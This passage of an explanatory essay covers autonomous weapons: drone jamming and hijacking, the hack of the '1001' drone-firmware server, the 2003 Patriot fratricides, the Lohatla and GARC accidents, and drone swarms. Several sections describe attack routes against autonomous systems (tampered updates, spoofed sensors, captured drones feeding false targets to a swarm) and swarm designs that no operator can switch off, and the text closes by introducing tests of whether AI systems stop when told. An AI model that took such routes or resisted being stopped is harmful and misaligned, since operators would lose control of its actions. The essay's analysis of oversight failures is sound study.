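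Armed forces have started to prepare their drones for capture. Khomenko's *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access* reports that Russian forces have wired explosives to the satellite terminals on some of their drones. Ukraine may have installed malware in its own that can block new software, reveal the location of whoever reuses the drone, or take the drone back, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Trojan horse drones expose Russian operators after capture*. Taking a drone back would be a real case of a hidden program turning a weapon on the people flying it, somewhat as in Wells's Murderbot stories. However, the claim comes from a video on social media, and both sides have reasons to spread it. The Russians are warning their own technicians, and Ukraine benefits if those technicians become afraid of captured drones.

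### What a drone gains and loses without a radio

The defence of Kyiv shows why armies want drones that don't depend on signals. Ukraine learned to mislead Shaheds that navigated by satellite. Russia began putting cameras on its long-range drones and linking them by mesh radio, in which each drone relays messages for the others, so that distant operators could steer them. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) described this in October 2026. *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (Safronov, 2026) reported that by 2 November Kyiv had a second jamming system, aimed at those radio links.

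Russia had meanwhile been making its drones less dependent on satellites. By 11 October, some could navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). On 2 December, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs. Beskrestnov said the two jamming systems had left the drones to find targets with their own equipment, so they were now striking essentially "anywhere". The attack killed nine people and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy, according to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026).

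Beskrestnov seems to have inferred this at least partly from where the drones hit, and he also pointed out that Ukraine depends on imported missiles to shoot them down. If he is right, the jamming worked but people still died, in places a Russian operator might not have chosen. We can't tell from one attack whether more or fewer people would have died without the jamming.

Hijackers cannot take over a drone without a radio link, like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, but its owner cannot call it back either if the target turns out to be a school or a ceasefire begins while it is in the air. This matters more when a drone searches a city until its fuel runs out than when it locks on to a tank for the last few seconds of its flight, which leave little time to reconsider anyway.

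Autonomy also doesn't make a drone impossible to subvert. It changes where an enemy has to attack:

- The sensors. A drone that trusts its camera can be wrong about what it sees, and an enemy can try to make it wrong, for example with dummy targets.
- The supply chain. Someone chooses the chips, trains the recognition software and loads the maps, and an enemy could tamper with any of these, as the Directorate does with the chips in *Ghost Fleet*.
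- The updates. Software that has to keep up with a changing war needs frequent replacement, and each new version is another chance to slip something in.

These attacks take more preparation than jamming, but the results could be worse, because a bad update can affect every drone that receives it, not only those within range of a jammer.

Armies' third option is to replace the radio with a cable. Both sides fly small drones that trail a thin optical fibre, and UNITED24 Media's *How reverse engineered Russian drones ended up flying for Ukraine* describes one that a Czech company copied from a captured Russian model. The pilot keeps control, and the enemy has no radio signal to block. But the drone can fly only as far as its fibre reaches, so it can't attack a city hundreds of kilometres away.

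### The attack on a software server

The closest thing to the seizure of a whole fleet took place on a computer network in Russia. Russian developers had written a program called "1001" that adapts consumer drones made by the Chinese company DJI for war. It removes the manufacturer's flight limits and makes the drones harder to spoof. Service centres install it from special laptops that get their updates from a remote server, and users can't download it themselves.

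Hackers broke into the servers that distribute 1001, a Russian program for repurposing civilian drones, displayed false messages on operators' laptops and then shut the system down. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reported the developers' figure of about 200,000 drones updated with 1001. The developers said the program was intact and the risk of hidden malicious code was "extremely low", though they told operators to disconnect the laptops as a precaution. They had customers to reassure and so a reason to play down the damage, but they also admitted the break-in, which Russian military suppliers rarely do.

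In *Battlestar Galactica*, the Cylons defeat the fleet through a navigation program installed on almost every ship. The attackers in Russia broke into a comparable system, one that distributes a single program to a huge number of drones, but as far as anyone has shown, they only shut it down. To turn the drones against their operators, they would have had to replace the program with an altered version and stay hidden while service centres installed it on each drone. Drones already at the front would have kept their old software until somebody connected them to a laptop again.

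## Real cases of automated weapons attacking their own side

Weapons also hit their own side without enemy tampering. Soldiers call this fratricide, and it happened long before computers. The best-documented cases involving automation come from the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its computer sorts the objects on the radar into types, such as aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, a person must approve firing (a human "in the loop"), while in automatic mode the battery fires unless somebody stops it (a human "on the loop").

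### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide. The system checked for a friendly identification signal and got none, so they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

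The computer had correctly applied its criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, but the criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. They covered the many types of missile available worldwide, when they should have been limited to the threat from Iraq.

An identification signal from the plane would have saved it. Coalition aircraft carried equipment that replies to encrypted or unencrypted radio signals from the ground. The battery could send the encrypted signal, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. Nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted signal into the battery. The investigators thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though without power the Tornado's equipment might not have replied to either signal.

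The crew also knew little about the air traffic around them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. People still made the decision to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

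The American inquiry put more weight on the British equipment. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence. The British board agreed that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, but it listed the transponder as one of eight contributing factors, five of which concerned the Patriot.

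### The F/A-18

After this accident, commanders tried to ensure a second look before any launch. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, but crews put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody set a launcher to "ready". Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes this arrangement in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

On 2 April, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that they prepare to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker and, with no missile there, hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

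Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said a battery mistook the plane itself for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then made it too. The reports reinforced one another, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

In Central Command's account, people deliberately attacked a target they had misidentified. In Hawley's, the system fired before anyone had decided to attack, because an officer didn't know or had forgotten what "ready" would do. This version suits the argument Hawley had made for years against automatic mode, but it also explains how a weapon aimed at a ballistic missile hit a fast jet, which Central Command's public summary does not.

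### How rare errors add up

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, argued that even very unlikely errors could cause such accidents when so many friendly aircraft were in the air. It counted 41,000 flights and 60 Patriot fire units, and said the possible observations of friendly aircraft were "in the millions". It didn't give an error rate, but we can see how the argument works by assuming one error in a million observations:

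- 41,000 flights × 60 units = 2.46 million possible observations
- 2.46 million × 1/1,000,000 = about 2.5 expected errors

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 91 percent. An average of one error in ten such wars would require an error rate of about one in 25 million.

The inputs are rough. The Board's breakdown comes to as many as 62 units, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* counts 54 batteries. Using the Army's figure would lower the result to 2.2. A bigger problem is the assumption that every unit observed every flight exactly once. The batteries were in eight countries, so many flights must have been out of range, while a battery could observe a nearby flight many times. Errors also aren't independent, since criteria that fit one descending Tornado would fit others. The calculation shows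 why accidents were likely, but it can't be used to estimate how many to expect.

Real targets were also rare. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles during the war, so friendly flights outnumbered them by more than 4,500 to one (the Board says 4,000). If the system had recognised all nine but mistaken one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, about half of its missile warnings would have been false, even though it would have classified about 99.98 percent of friendly flights correctly.

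The accident rate depends on whether we divide by engagements or by flights. Two of the 11 engagements that Hawley counted were fratricides, which is 18 percent. Two losses in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. A pilot would care more about the rate per flight, but a crew that sees a warning needs to know the rate per engagement.

### What the operator can do

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international-relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied air-defence systems and several of their accidents, including the Patriot cases. They argue that decades of automation have left operators with a nominal role. A person still approves or can veto an attack, but may lack the time, information or understanding of the machine to question its output. They also worry that armies and governments now accept this as normal, which lowers the standard of human control for newer weapons.

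Hawley, who worked for the US Army, reached a similar view. Army rules required "positive human control" of air-defence systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone sitting at the controls. The general in charge of air-defence training described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at monitoring a machine that is almost always right, and the Army made this problem worse by cutting training and crew experience after the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War.

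Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles meant to intercept them at the edge of space. Accepting a high risk of error made sense there, but the Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace crowded with friendly planes.

Defenders of automation reply that it also prevents human errors and works at speeds people can't match. None of the nine ballistic missiles that the Patriots engaged caused damage or deaths. Hawley accepts that a mass attack could overwhelm operators who are too closely involved. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the Patriots' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented further fratricide but would have left the troops the Patriots protected exposed if more missiles had come.

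People also attack their own side when no computer has classified the target. In the same war, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, which the Board says was mistaken for an enemy missile system. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* records that three days after the loss of the Tornado, a British tank fired on another British tank outside Basra and killed two soldiers.

In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. *Machine Failing* (2024) includes the Vincennes and the Patriots among the accidents it traces partly to the way the military buys and develops software, so human error wasn't the only cause.

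The reply shows that removing the automation wouldn't end fratricide. It is a weaker answer to Bode and Watts, who worry that a person assigned to catch the machine's errors may be unable to. The Defense Science Board itself recommended more operator control, along with changes to software, displays and training. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had improved its training and now taught crews to question the system, but errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

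### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, South African soldiers were practising at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape, with eight twin-barrelled anti-aircraft guns placed 20 metres apart. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, said the guns could fire under computer control, but the crews had set them to manual and clamped the barrels in position. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

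The first press report, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), made the gun sound much more like a runaway robot. It described a "wildly swinging computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines. If Lekota's figures are right, the gun fired very few of those shells.

People offered several explanations:

- Software. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on air-defence upgrades in the 1990s, told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials and knock down the steel poles meant to restrain it. He had also heard that the manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control.
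- A jammed shell. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) carried the opinion of a specialist from the defence publisher Jane's that a jammed round could have set off other ammunition and spun the turret.
- A broken part. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported the official finding that a connection had failed between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The manufacturer hadn't told South Africa about an earlier pin failure in another country.
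- Missing barriers. After the inquiry ruled out software and negligence, Young told Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, that the gun seemed to have lacked end-stops, which would have blocked the swing and cut the power.

The broken part is the explanation with the best physical evidence, because inspectors found the same damage in other guns. It is also compatible with Young's later criticism, since a failed connection could have made the gun turn and missing end-stops could have let it turn far enough to hit the other crews.

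Outsiders can't check how the inquiry ruled out software, though. The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) reported that opposition politicians were demanding the completed report, and Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* shows them still asking for it under a later minister. On the official account, the gun was in manual mode and didn't select anyone as a target, so the incident is a poor example of an autonomous weapon turning on its operators, although it is often cited as one.

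### Drone boats off California

Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes an account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* of a US Navy accident on 23 June 2025. The Navy was preparing to test small uncrewed boats called Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARCs. A support boat was towing one out of harbour when the GARC's engine started. Its autonomy software had switched on, and the software required it to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, including the support boat. The GARC sped off with the support boat still attached, swung from side to side in front of it, and capsized it.

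The towboat's captain, who had no way to take control of the GARC, ended up in the water. The GARC then turned and sped towards him. Another captain put his boat between them, and a third boat picked the man up. The episode took about three minutes.

The 80-metre rule is a simple example of a misspecified objective, because it makes sense at sea but not when the vessel is under tow. The rule explains why the GARC pulled away but not why it came back, which Manson says remains unclear.

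Accounts differ on how the software came on. Manson says that an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the safety lock. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" but didn't answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. A source in Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, blamed both human error and software failures. All three accounts would fit if an operator disabled the lock by mistake and a software fault followed. The boats later got a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of their operating mode.

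A few weeks later, another test boat stalled, and a GARC ran into it while officials were trying to fix the software. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* describes the GARC hitting a wave, riding over the other boat's foredeck and apparently carrying on. Reuters reported that the Pentagon then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats.

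Neither accident was an attack, and Manson writes that the programme's managers weren't yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. In July 2026, Barrett reported in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* that the GARC had since taken part in such an exercise. A mistaken steering command doesn't necessarily fire a weapon, but it is harder to approach an armed boat that moves unexpectedly, or to rescue people from it.

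### Which faults recur

All three faults from the stories about orders followed too far also occur in the real accidents.

| Accident | Bad rule | Misidentified target | Failure to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Missile criteria fitted a descending plane | Yes, because of the rule | One minute to decide, and training to trust the system |
| F/A-18, 2003 | None established | Yes | "Ready" order undid the standby safeguard, on Hawley's account |
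| Lohatla, 2007 | None | None, since the gun wasn't selecting targets | No end-stops, according to Young |
| Towed GARC, 2025 | Keep 80 metres from everything | None established | Towboat captain had no controls |

The most common failure is that people do not stop the weapon. In fiction, the machine often defeats attempts to stop it, as the M-5 does in *Star Trek*. ED-209 in *RoboCop* is closer to reality, because its technicians are too slow. In the real cases, the people nearby had too little time, misunderstood a setting or had no controls within reach, and none of the weapons resisted them.

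### What accident records leave out

Investigators can often find causes because they have wreckage, recordings and witnesses, but an inquiry can still take a long time, even when the countries involved are allies. The Public Accounts Committee says the Tornado inquiry lasted 12 months, partly because Britain had difficulty getting American technical data in a usable format.

Accident records are poor evidence of how often weapons go wrong. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many hours each weapon was switched on, how many friendly forces were in range and how many errors ended harmlessly. Armies seldom publish these figures. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriot close calls in 1991, which a count of fatal accidents would miss.

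Secrecy makes the records even less complete. The Defense Science Board released a summary of its Patriot report but classified the rest. Civilian accidents can be easier to study. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) describes a US safety board's findings on a pleasure boat that ran over a drone collecting water samples. The board issued six safety recommendations. By contrast, public knowledge of the Navy's drone-boat accidents comes mainly from short statements, anonymous sources and Manson's book.

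The Kargu-2 drones in Libya are harder to assess because there was no accident inquiry. The UN panel said they were programmed to attack without a data link, which describes what they could do but doesn't establish that they chose their own targets in a particular attack. The panel also did not say that a Kargu-2 acting alone had killed anyone.

Even if the drones did choose their targets, they attacked opposing fighters, so this wouldn't be fratricide. To find out what happened, investigators would need records from the people who launched the drones, or something like the unencrypted computer that Ukrainian experts recovered after the Zaporizhzhia strike.

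## Trials and use of drones that coordinate with each other

Armies are now testing groups of drones that, unlike the weapons in those accidents, are built to divide work among themselves. Ukraine is using some in combat.

### How a swarm works

A swarm has no pilot for each drone, and often no leader. Each drone runs the same short program many times a second, using its own sensors and whatever nearby drones send it. Systems differ in detail, but a typical cycle goes like this:

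1. Reporting. The drone broadcasts its position, heading, battery level and current job, and listens for the same from its neighbours.
2. Spacing. If a neighbour is too close, it moves away. If it has drifted too far from the group, it moves back.
3. Heading. It turns towards the average heading of the drones around it. A drone flying at 0° with neighbours at 0°, 0° and 40° would turn to 10°, the average of all four.
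4. Task-sharing. For each open job, such as searching a field, it works out how well placed it is and announces a bid. The best bid wins. If the winner goes silent, the others assume they have lost it and bid again.

The spacing and heading rules come from computer animation. In the 1980s the programmer Craig Reynolds used similar rules to make simulated birds flock. In a harmless example of emergent behaviour, the flock split around obstacles and rejoined, although none of the rules were about flocks.

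Drones in a group can relay messages to one another, so none needs a radio that reaches the far side of the group. Suppose 100 drones fly in a ten-by-ten square and each can reach only the drones directly beside, ahead of and behind it. A message from one corner takes 18 transmissions to reach the opposite corner. If each transmission takes a tenth of a second, every drone receives the message in under two seconds.

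According to Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis from a Ukrainian military site, a hundred drones on pre-programmed routes are a large salvo, but they become something like a swarm if they exchange information and redistribute targets after losses. Russia's attacks with hundreds of Shaheds are salvos by this test, since there is no public evidence that the drones coordinate targets in flight. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb was also a salvo. In June 2025, 117 small drones hidden deep inside Russia attacked its bomber bases, after Ukrainian planners had spent eighteen months coordinating the operation.

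### The Perdix trial

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The Department of Defense (2017) announced that the drones had made collective decisions, flown in changing formations and closed the gaps left by lost drones. Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had designed the original Perdix. The military version used only commercial parts and had to survive being ejected from a fighter's flare dispenser at 0.6 times the speed of sound.

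William Roper, who ran the office behind the trial, described the drones as sharing "one distributed brain". The swarm had no leader and adapted as drones joined or left. Roper also said that humans would always be in the loop in the Pentagon's future battle network, but this was a promise about policy that nothing in the drones' coordination would enforce. The trial showed that a large group could fly together without a leader on a test range. It didn't include an attack or an enemy trying to jam the drones.

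### Small swarms in Ukraine

Ten years later, the swarms used in combat are much smaller. Militarnyi describes Styx, a system from the company Swarmer, in which an operator sets the mission and the target area. The drones then divide up scouting and attacking, adjust their routes and react to losses without a separate command for each decision. Ukraine has coordinated groups of three, eight and 25 drones in this way, but not hundreds. Militarnyi concludes that neither side has fought with true swarms at scale.

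Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. But they develop such systems themselves and are urging NATO to adopt them, and "supported" could include missions in which a single drone used the software to navigate. The figure is better evidence that the software works under jamming than that swarms are common.

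In their account, a person confirms each target and makes the final decision to attack, which keeps a human in the loop. Militarnyi's description gives the drones more freedom. Both accounts can be true if the operator approves a target and the drones work out which of them hits it and when.

Much of the demand comes from a shortage of people. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that one Ukrainian unit has a single pilot running five bomber drones. Other units use group control to carry supplies. According to an announcement by Ukraine's defence ministry, relayed in Texty.org.ua's *Ціла група дронів одночасно* (2026), the operator marks a zone on a map and the system plots routes that keep the drones from colliding. The operator takes manual control only for the last part of the trip. The ministry's figures show that one assault battalion doubled its deliveries in a month.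 This kind of group control is simpler than a swarm because a central program can plan all the routes, so the drones don't have to coordinate with each other.

### Demonstrations in the United States and China

On 8 January 2026, American troops at Camp Blanding, Florida, launched four small drones at a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led the other three to their targets, and one operator commanded all four. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reported that officials called it the first such attack with live explosives on American soil. When asked, an official didn't specify whether the drones had used AI. A group that follows a leader is simpler than Perdix and easier to stop, since an enemy can target the leader.

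Auterion, whose software flew the drones, went further and called the test a global first for lethal attacks by several small drones under one person's control, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. That claim appears to conflict with Swarmer's record in Ukraine and with reports that Israel used a swarm in Gaza in 2021.

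When Pentagon officials invited companies to join Swarm Forge, the programme behind the Florida test, they wrote that the United States lacks both the inventory and the doctrine to use massed, coordinated robots. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reported that companies needed to fly only four drones at once to take part in the next trial, in June. The Pentagon picked 25 companies for that trial, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*.

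Other American efforts are at a similar stage. In September the Air Force was still looking for drone swarms to guard its bases (Peck, 2026, *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security*). In November the Army tested coordinated drone strikes with live ammunition in Germany (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*).

A separate competition offers up to $100 million in awards for software that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for a mixed fleet. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) quotes a general who wants the human, as "the ethical decision maker", to always understand what the system is doing and why. The Pentagon had not published results by 19 November, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let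 One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

China claims the largest numbers of coordinated drones. In January 2026, state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, which shared out tasks and switched between scouting, decoy and attack roles (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026, *PLA Watch*). The Atlas system, made by the state-owned company CETC, has launch vehicles that carry 48 drones each and a command vehicle that can manage 96, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*. CETC's engineers told state television that the drones could finish a mission together without a signal or human control.

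Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, thinks that similar claims by Chinese civilian firms add some credibility to CETC's. They add a little, but firms competing for the same contracts have the same reason to exaggerate. Statements by CETC's own research institute are better evidence because they include admissions that don't help sales. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, a Chinese state media report, relays the institute's view that the industry focuses too much on hype and that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive but be useless in combat. The institute calls swarms of identical drones mature, but says mixed swarms still have trouble when an enemy disrupts their signals.

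### When ten drones share a mistake

Sharing information makes a swarm faster, but it also lets each drone's errors spread to the others. Suppose ten drones look at a civilian vehicle, and each has a 5 percent chance of mistaking it for a target. The group's response depends on its rule for combining their reports and on whether their mistakes are independent.

- One report triggers an attack. The group is right only if all ten drones are right, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. It therefore errs about 40 percent of the time.
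- Three drones must agree. The chances of no mistakes, exactly one and exactly two are about 59.9, 31.5 and 7.5 percent. That leaves a chance of about 1 percent that three or more drones are wrong together.
- All ten share the same flaw. If one drone mistakes the vehicle, they all do. Agreement no longer helps, and the group errs 5 percent of the time under either rule.

Real drones would fall somewhere in between. Suppose a shared flaw causes 2 of the 5 percentage points of error and independent mistakes cause the rest. With three drones required to agree, the group errs about 2.3 percent of the time. Nearly all of that comes from the shared flaw, so adding more drones would hardly change the rate.

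Shared flaws are likely because the drones in a swarm usually run the same recognition software. In the British Army's *Strength in swarms*, a drone pilot from the Irish Guards describes feeding in images of battlefield objects as "a mammoth task". If those images leave out farm trailers carrying pipes, none of the drones will have learned to tell such a trailer from a rocket launcher. Voting would also fail if one drone's report made the next drone more likely to report the same thing. According to US Central Command, something like that happened among the Patriot crews in 2003, when their misidentifications of the F/A-18 reinforced one another.

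Requiring drones to agree on a target also makes them miss more real ones. If only three drones can see a real target and each independently recognises it 80 percent of the time, all three will agree on it just 51 percent of the time. An army losing tanks because its drones missed targets would be tempted to let two drones decide, or one.

### Faulty and hostile members

A drone that is broken, or that an enemy has altered, can lead its neighbours off course. If four drones follow the heading rule and all receive one another's signals, three might be flying at 0° while the fourth is stuck at 40°. Because the fourth never turns, the other three keep turning towards its heading, reaching 10° at the first update, 17.5° at the second and about 38° by the tenth.

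One defence is for each drone to ignore the most extreme reports in each direction. The healthy drones discard the 40° report and fly straight on. Saulnier and colleagues applied this idea to groups of robots in *Resilient Flocking for Mobile Robot Teams* (2017). It works only if each robot receives reports from enough neighbours for the good reports to outnumber the bad ones, so the group has to stay close together, which makes it easier to hit or jam.

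A robot that partly fails can disrupt a swarm more than one that fails completely. *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013) describes experiments in which Jan Dyre Bjerknes and Alan Winfield deliberately caused failures in a group of small robots moving together towards a beacon. A robot that failed completely was only an obstacle, but one whose motors had failed while its signals still worked held the others back, because they kept trying to stay with it. Bjerknes and Winfield found that with such partial failures a swarm becomes less reliable as it grows, which contradicts the usual claim that larger swarms are more reliable. If each robot has a 1 percent chance of failing this way, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent in a group of ten and about 63 percent in a group of 100.

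Volker Strobel, Eduardo Castelló Ferrer and Marco Dorigo studied robots that send false information in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (2018). Engineers call a member of a group "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way, including maliciously. In the simulation, 20 robots had to agree whether a floor had more black or white tiles by observing the tiles and exchanging opinions with nearby robots. An established method for reaching agreement performed poorly once some robots were hostile. A version in which the robots kept a shared, tamper-resistant record of votes, and excluded members whose reports didn't fit, performed clearly better. But keeping such a record requires steady communication, which an enemy would try to jam.

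In *Social Integration of Robots into Groups of Cockroaches* (2007), José Halloy and colleagues describe putting four small robots among 12 cockroaches and offering the group two shelters, one darker than the other. The robots carried the cockroaches' scent, so the insects accepted them. Cockroaches on their own gathered in the lighter shelter in 27 percent of trials. When the robots favoured the lighter shelter, the mixed group chose it in 61 percent. The robots, a quarter of the group, had reversed its usual choice, although in many trials the cockroaches still led them to the darker shelter.

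A drone captured with its radio keys intact might be able to rejoin its old group and report false targets. Nobody has publicly shown an enemy doing this to a military swarm, but Russian workshops already repair and reprogram captured Ukrainian drones. The drone's former owners could prevent this by quickly cancelling the keys of any drone that fails to return.

### Could two automated forces start a war?

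Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, worries that two such forces could end up in a battle that neither government chose. In *Army of None* (2018), he argues that each side will automate its responses because the slower side loses. Each will also keep its programming secret, so nobody can test how the two will interact. The machines may then keep reacting to each other until a battle has begun. Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash".

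The crash took place on 6 May 2010. According to the American regulators' report, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program matched its pace to the volume of trading and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them among themselves, which raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster. In one stretch of 14 seconds, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Dow Jones index fell by roughly 9 percent during the day, most of it in minutes. Then the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

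Part of the analogy holds well. The selling program had a misspecified objective, but this did serious harm only because of how other programs responded to the program. A simpler case occurred on Amazon in 2011, when one bookseller's program set its price for a textbook at 0.998 times a second seller's price, and the second seller's program set its price at 1.27 times the first's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 percent a round, until it reached nearly $24 million.

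Weapons could follow the same arithmetic. If each side answers an attack with one and a half times as many drones, a single drone leads to a reply of about 58 after ten exchanges. The exchange dies out if each side instead sends half as many drones as it faced. The danger therefore depends on the rules for replying as well as on speed, and a government can choose rules that make each reply smaller than the attack before it.

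DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the Chinese military's newspaper think drone warfare moves too fast for the military's chain of command. They point to Delta, the system Ukrainian units use to share battlefield information. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers make more decisions themselves.

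The analogy with trading programs is weaker because drones are limited by their speed and number. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres, and a launcher that holds 48 drones must be reloaded after launching them. People would often have time to step in, provided they could reach the drones and understood what was happening. Missiles and cyber attacks leave much less time.

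In other respects, mistakes are harder to contain in war than in the market. The exchange could stop everyone's trading at once, and officials later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No one has the authority to pause two armies, as Scharre points out, and the sinking of a ship can't be reversed.

There is no evidence from real forces. The war in Ukraine isn't a good test of the idea because the two sides were already fighting before they had such drones. A better test would be a crisis between countries still at peace, with automated boats or aircraft patrolling the same waters. The research organisation RAND ran a war game of a similar crisis for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), and found that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. This was a single game in which people decided how the machines would behave, so it shows that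 Scharre's worry is plausible but not how likely it is.

### How close the swarms come to the novels

Drones can coordinate without step-by-step command. On the grades used for the stories, this has been seen in service for groups of up to about 25 drones and shown in tests for about a hundred. *Kill Decision* gets this part right. Nobody has reported a swarm that builds its own members, as the claws' factories do in "Second Variety", or one that feeds itself like the robots of *Horizon Zero Dawn*. There is also no public case of a swarm choosing its own mission or turning on its operators. All four remain "not shown", though most of these systems are only a few years old and an army might not announce that its drones had attacked its own troops.

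Some features the Pentagon has requested would make its swarms more like Sheckley's watchbirds, which kept learning in service and shared what they learned. The Swarm Forge document lists "adaptive and emergent behaviors" among the desired features, along with "in-field learning", which would let the software adjust its confidence threshold for targets and the types of target it recognises during a mission. The Pentagon also wants the operator to be able to adjust the recognition software. It wants the swarm to stay under "meaningful human command" while needing "minimal operator intervention", though it is hard to have much of both.

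The same document calls for decentralised control, so that the swarm has no single point of failure. This also removes the single place from which someone could switch it off. An order to stop has to pass from drone to drone like any other message, and if jamming has split the swarm in two, only one half will get it. Designers could make each drone stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. But then an enemy could stop the swarm by jamming it, and armies want swarms largely because they keep working when jammed.

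## Experiments on whether AI systems disobey their operators

In May 2023, a US Air Force officer seemed to tell a conference about a simulation in which a drone killed the person giving it orders. No such simulation had taken place, but researchers have since tested whether real AI systems stop when told to and keep to their permissions.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

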